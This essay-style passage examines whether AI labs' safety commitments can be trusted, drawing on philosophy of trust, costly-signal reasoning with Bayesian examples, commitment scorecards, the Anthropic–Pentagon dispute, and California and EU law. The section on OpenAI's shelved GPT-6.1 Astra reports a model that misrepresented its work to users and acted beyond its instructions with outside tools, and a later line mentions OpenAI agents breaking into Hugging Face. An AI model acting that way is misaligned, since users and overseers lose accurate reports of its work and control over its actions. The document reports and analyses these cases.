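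The lack of cases is weak evidence that the trust is powerless. Anthropic said from the start it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in daily business, and trustees who do their job well may persuade executives to drop a bad plan before anyone outside hears about it. Executives may also avoid proposing things they expect the trustees to oppose. But trustees who always went along with the founders would leave the same public record. Gadinis expects the public record to become a little more informative now that Anthropic has public shareholders, who will ask questions the company has good reason to answer.

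A decision Anthropic made in 2026 looks like the kind the trust was meant for. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees could make sure the company's leaders had reason to do more than put first place in the market above everything else. It gave two examples, evaluating future models carefully for catastrophic risks and giving them "nation-state level security". In February 2026, seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, Anthropic turned its commitment to that level of security into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the trustees first, but what the trustees said is not public.

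## What would justify trusting a lab's commitments?

Outsiders can't find out many things about a lab, including what the trustees advised on Anthropic's security commitment. So a legislator or job applicant has to judge a lab mostly by what it publishes and does in public.

### Trust and reliance

We rely on many things that we don't trust. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying their trust. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will, which gives them a chance to harm you that you don't expect them to take. If a shop has sold poisoned food, its customers may keep buying there because they know the owner wants to protect his profits. Relying on him for that reason doesn't require trusting him.

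A bank that uses a lab's model can rely on the lab in the same way. It may expect the lab to test carefully because a disaster would ruin the lab's sales. It would trust the lab, in Baier's sense, only if it expected the lab to test carefully out of concern for the people a disaster would hurt.

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), the philosopher Katherine Hawley doubted that the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability is worth keeping for organizations. She explains that we need it for individuals because they have no general duty to be reliable. A neighbor may rely on the noise of schoolchildren going out at noon as a reminder to have lunch, but the headteacher does the neighbor no wrong if she keeps them indoors. Calling people trustworthy or untrustworthy makes sense only where they do owe us reliability. With institutions, we can simply require reliability in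 the ways that matter to us. Hawley is confident of this only for public institutions, and most AI developers are private companies, so somebody would have to impose the requirement on them.

Hawley thinks people who feel betrayed by a company's deception can direct their resentment at individuals, so this resentment isn't a reason to keep the idea of trusting groups. She compares an organization's statement to a reading from a complex machine, whose designers and operators are responsible for its accuracy. If a lab publishes a false safety report, we can resent whoever wrote and approved it without knowing their names, just as we resent whoever painted graffiti on our door. She argues that anyone who wants to keep the idea of trusting groups must show what it adds, though she doesn't claim to have proved that groups can't be trustworthy.

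In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts that resenting a corporation may be a mistake, but argues that trust doesn't depend on resentment. On his account, we trust a group when we are confident that it will act on a commitment it has and is able to carry out. We can rely on a group without trusting it in this sense. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to let him escape punishment, and someone who distrusts drug companies could have relied on their desire for profit to produce a Covid vaccine quickly.

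Hawley could reply that we really trust the people inside the group. Bennett answers that we can stay confident in an institution after its staff changes, or without knowing anyone who works there. We can also doubt an institution full of trustworthy people because we expect its bureaucracy to defeat them.

Hawley seems right that reliability is enough for a regulator, who needs the lab to do what it promised, whatever its reasons. But those reasons are evidence of how long the lab will remain reliable. A lab that tests its models only to protect its reputation will probably test less carefully where nobody can see. Bennett would say that a regulator who uses motives this way is still only predicting behavior. He also values confidence that an institution is on your side, which probably matters more to an employee who gives ten years of her career to the lab than to a regulator.

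Labs also invite people to rely on them. Clark (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that a business takes on an obligation when it offers others its reliability as a reason to act. A lab does this if it recruits researchers by pointing to a safety pledge. A researcher who took the job for that reason has a legitimate complaint if the lab drops the pledge, even if she never thought a company could feel good will toward her.

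### Why costly choices are better evidence than statements

Writing that safety comes first takes almost no effort, so careful and careless companies both write it. One problem with signals of good intent, according to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), is "fakeability", or how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

A lab's commitment is harder to fake if it is a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without losing something. The brief describes four kinds. A lab can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for example by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on costs that continue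 for years, such as regular outside inspections. It can also pay for something that may later earn the money back, such as research that makes its models easier to interpret.

Helen Toner co-wrote the brief while she was on OpenAI's board. It praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and contrasted this with the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman complained to her about the brief a few weeks before the board fired him.

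An expensive act is good evidence that a company holds a value only if a company without that value would be less willing to pay for it. For example, if a safety institute costs a lab $10 million and brings in $50 million of new business, a lab that cared only about profit would build one too.

Bayes' rule shows how much an act should change an outsider's mind. Let V be the hypothesis that a company holds safety as a value, and R the hypothesis that it only protects its reputation. For simplicity, assume that one of these is true. After seeing the company do E, the outsider should believe V with probability

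P(V | E) = P(E | V)P(V) / [P(E | V)P(V) + P(E | R)P(R)]

Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that the company holds the value and that it is only protecting its reputation. One of the company's models then causes an embarrassing accident, and the company publicly delays the next one. Suppose a company that held the value would do this 90 percent of the time, and a company protecting its reputation would do it 80 percent of the time because the accident had drawn public attention. The probability that the company holds the value rises from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent. The delay may have cost the company a lot, but the outsider has learned almost nothing about the company's values.

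| What the company does | Chance if it holds the value | Chance if it protects its reputation | Probability that it holds the value, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly delays a model after an accident | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Releases the model on time after the accident | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Gives up a large contract over a danger that no outsider knew about | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The outsider learns more if the company doesn't delay than if it does, because nearly every company would delay, whether or not it held the value. Giving up the contract is much stronger evidence that the company holds the value than delaying is, although even a company that held the value would usually find some way to keep the contract. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a company that holds the value is to take the action, compared with a company that doesn't. That ratio is six to one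 for giving up the contract and only nine to eight for delaying.

Many weak signs don't necessarily add up to a strong one. If each public delay were independent evidence, ten of them would raise an outsider's estimate that a company holds the value from 50 to about 76 percent. But suppose that 90 percent of companies with the value and 80 percent of reputation-minded companies always delay after an accident, and the rest never do. The first delay raises the estimate to 53 percent, and the next nine add nothing, because any company that delayed once would have delayed every time.

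### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on their systems' limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much evidence the 16 companies had published that they were keeping these commitments.

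Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The results section gives this average as 22.9 percent, but it can't be that high when 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.

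A zero means the company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them passed automatically for having no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

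Even a deserved point doesn't show that a commitment constrained the company. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know its abilities. They recommend that companies disclose what they did only because of a commitment. Outsiders need this information to tell whether a commitment constrained a company, but it would come from the company itself.

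Ratings by outside experts are broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, but no company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

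The index mixes technical testing with governance and transparency, so a high score doesn't mean that any particular model is safe. Its findings about change over time may be more useful than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Since all four competitors retreated from similar promises, shared pressure is a better explanation than a separate loss of conviction at each company.

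### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop them, despite what he described as threats to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems and to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. He wrote that the Pentagon had also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for American adversaries.

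According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The dispute was therefore partly over who should decide on legal uses. The Pentagon offered a compromise, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

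The day after Amodei's refusal, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. The Pentagon confirmed the supply-chain designation on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation affected only customers' direct work on Pentagon contracts, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic went to court. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

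OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day Trump turned against Anthropic. The agreement allowed all lawful uses. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but the wording it first published mostly tied them to existing law and Pentagon policy. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept control of its models' safeguards and planned to involve its own security-cleared staff. It argued that these measures would protect people better than contract terms alone.

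Google reportedly agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence because the company knew about the threats beforehand and two large competitors found terms they could accept. But there are other explanations. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's limits on military use as a way to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, which fits this account. Anthropic may also have feared losing researchers. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter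 supporting its limits, and its own staff probably felt at least as strongly. Or it may have expected the Pentagon to give in. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and another as essential to it.

None of these explanations makes the refusal an easy choice. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, but nobody could be sure in February how far the government would go or how many customers would leave. Suppose an outsider thinks that a company holding the value would refuse 70 percent of the time, and that a company protecting its reputation would refuse only 20 percent of the time. If she started out 50 percent confident that Anthropic held the value, the refusal should raise her confidence to 78 percent. Anthropic's persistence is also some evidence, because it could have tried to settle once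 the designation took effect, when it knew more about the consequences.

The refusal is much weaker evidence that the value belongs to the company rather than to its chief executive. Amodei would presumably have refused whether the limits were Anthropic's settled policy or only his own conviction, so the refusal isn't a reason to favor either explanation.

It is also unclear how far the evidence extends to other safety commitments. Anthropic doesn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they may prove critical to national defense once they are reliable, and offered to help with the research. Two days before he refused the Pentagon, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who said that Anthropic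 was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. A company that gives up a contract over surveillance may still refuse to fall behind its competitors to reduce catastrophic risk. Someone relying on a particular commitment should look for evidence about that commitment.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also push ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.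 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI gave up a finished and more capable model in a close race because of its own test results, without any regulator ordering it to. One would expect this if OpenAI holds safety as a value.

However, people who pay for an AI agent don't want it to lie about its work or exceed its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved the model too. OpenAI also had reason to protect its reputation, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A second scandal in October could have hurt it more than missing a release. Shelving the model was also a limited loss, because OpenAI was already working on better models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

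Knowing how OpenAI made the decision would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. If a similar test, with a threshold set in advance, stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over the objections of executives who wanted to launch, OpenAI's procedures constrained the company. If the executives looked at the results and decided that the launch wasn't worth the trouble, the company did what its leaders wanted. OpenAI's public explanation is compatible with both possibilities.

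OpenAI's earlier caution with the first Astra model is somewhat easier to connect to a rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model's cybersecurity abilities were in the top category, "critical". The company applied the stricter rule without being certain that the model had reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with its weapons safeguards in 2025.

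Anthropic took the opposite position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had announced a delay of its own. A ranking of the two companies' values based on which one was pausing would have reversed within four months. The companies were dealing with different models and incidents, so comparing their pauses isn't a fair way to judge how much each one cares.

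### OpenAI's computing pledge and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised Sutskever and Leike's team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. When both men left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

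The pledge was less generous than it sounded. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would supply 100 units of work over the four years, so the team was due 20. If OpenAI used 25 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 1,000 in all. The team's 20 units would be 2 percent of that total, and OpenAI would still have kept its word. OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team should get each year, so a slow start wouldn't by itself have broken the promise.

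After OpenAI disbanded the team, it was hard to see how the company could still keep the promise as made. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups, which might be a sensible way to organize it. Perhaps its leaders had never cared much about the problem and wanted to attract researchers who did. Or they may have meant what they said in July and then found that they needed the same chips to serve ChatGPT's users. The crisis over Altman's dismissal is another possible cause, because Sutskever lost most of his influence as a result. All three explanations would be discouraging to someone who joined OpenAI because of the pledge. The company published no record of how much computing power the team received, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left and talked to reporters.

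Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted longer. Google made it in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The principles may have cost Google a great deal of money, or Google may have cited them to save face while leaving a competition it expected to lose.

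When Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. A company could reach this conclusion without changing its values between 2018 and 2025, because the world had become more dangerous. But Google's incentives had also changed. Military customers had become more attractive, and protest riskier for employees. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people over demonstrations against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. If Google had made the pledge mainly to calm its staff, it had less reason to keep the pledge once they had less power.

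The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta along with Google DeepMind among the companies that retreated from earlier bans on military use, and its reviewers flagged this shift as an emerging risk. Anthropic already worked closely with the military when it refused in February, so its refusal set a limit on that work.

### What law changes

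The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, in its discussion of Baier, that people who monitor and constrain someone's behavior may rely on that person but don't trust them. Law lets outsiders rely on a lab without trusting it. If a prosecutor can punish the lab for lying, a customer doesn't need to know whether it values honesty, but she does need to know what the law requires and whether the prosecutor would find out about a lie.

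California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use, how they protect model weights and who ensures the company follows the framework. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The developers must also follow their frameworks and may not make materially false statements about whether they have.

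The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It gives companies a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
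|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework? | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office sees all of it; the public may get a summary |
| Is there a minimum level of safety? | No | The company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by criteria it has set and justified |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
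| Can the company rewrite the framework? | Yes, but it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, but it must record how and why, and send the AI Office the update within five business days |

California's $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, while the largest European fine would cost that company $1.5 billion. The California penalty may still matter if a finding that a company lied about safety frightens its customers and investors. The European Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which would often cost more than a fine.

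The European code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring the kind of pause that Anthropic stopped promising. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable isn't supposed to continue until it has reduced them. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to weak criteria, so a signatory has to defend them to a body that doesn't profit from the model.

Whistleblowers matter because officials can't act on violations they never hear about. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger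 must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to the press. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the code describes protection from retaliation as part of a healthy approach to risk.

Companies draft their own rules, so ambiguous wording, intended or not, can also limit how much these laws can enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously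 for long periods.

Companies can also decide which promises to bring under the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California can't necessarily punish the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, but it may be able to act if the company misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

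Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a company to tell the public before it weakens its framework. Under SB 53, the California law, a lab could apparently relax a safeguard and release a model the same day, then take up to 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. The lab would have to report on the model at release, and it couldn't falsely claim to have followed the old safeguard. But a customer who relied on that safeguard could use the new model for weeks before learning of the change.
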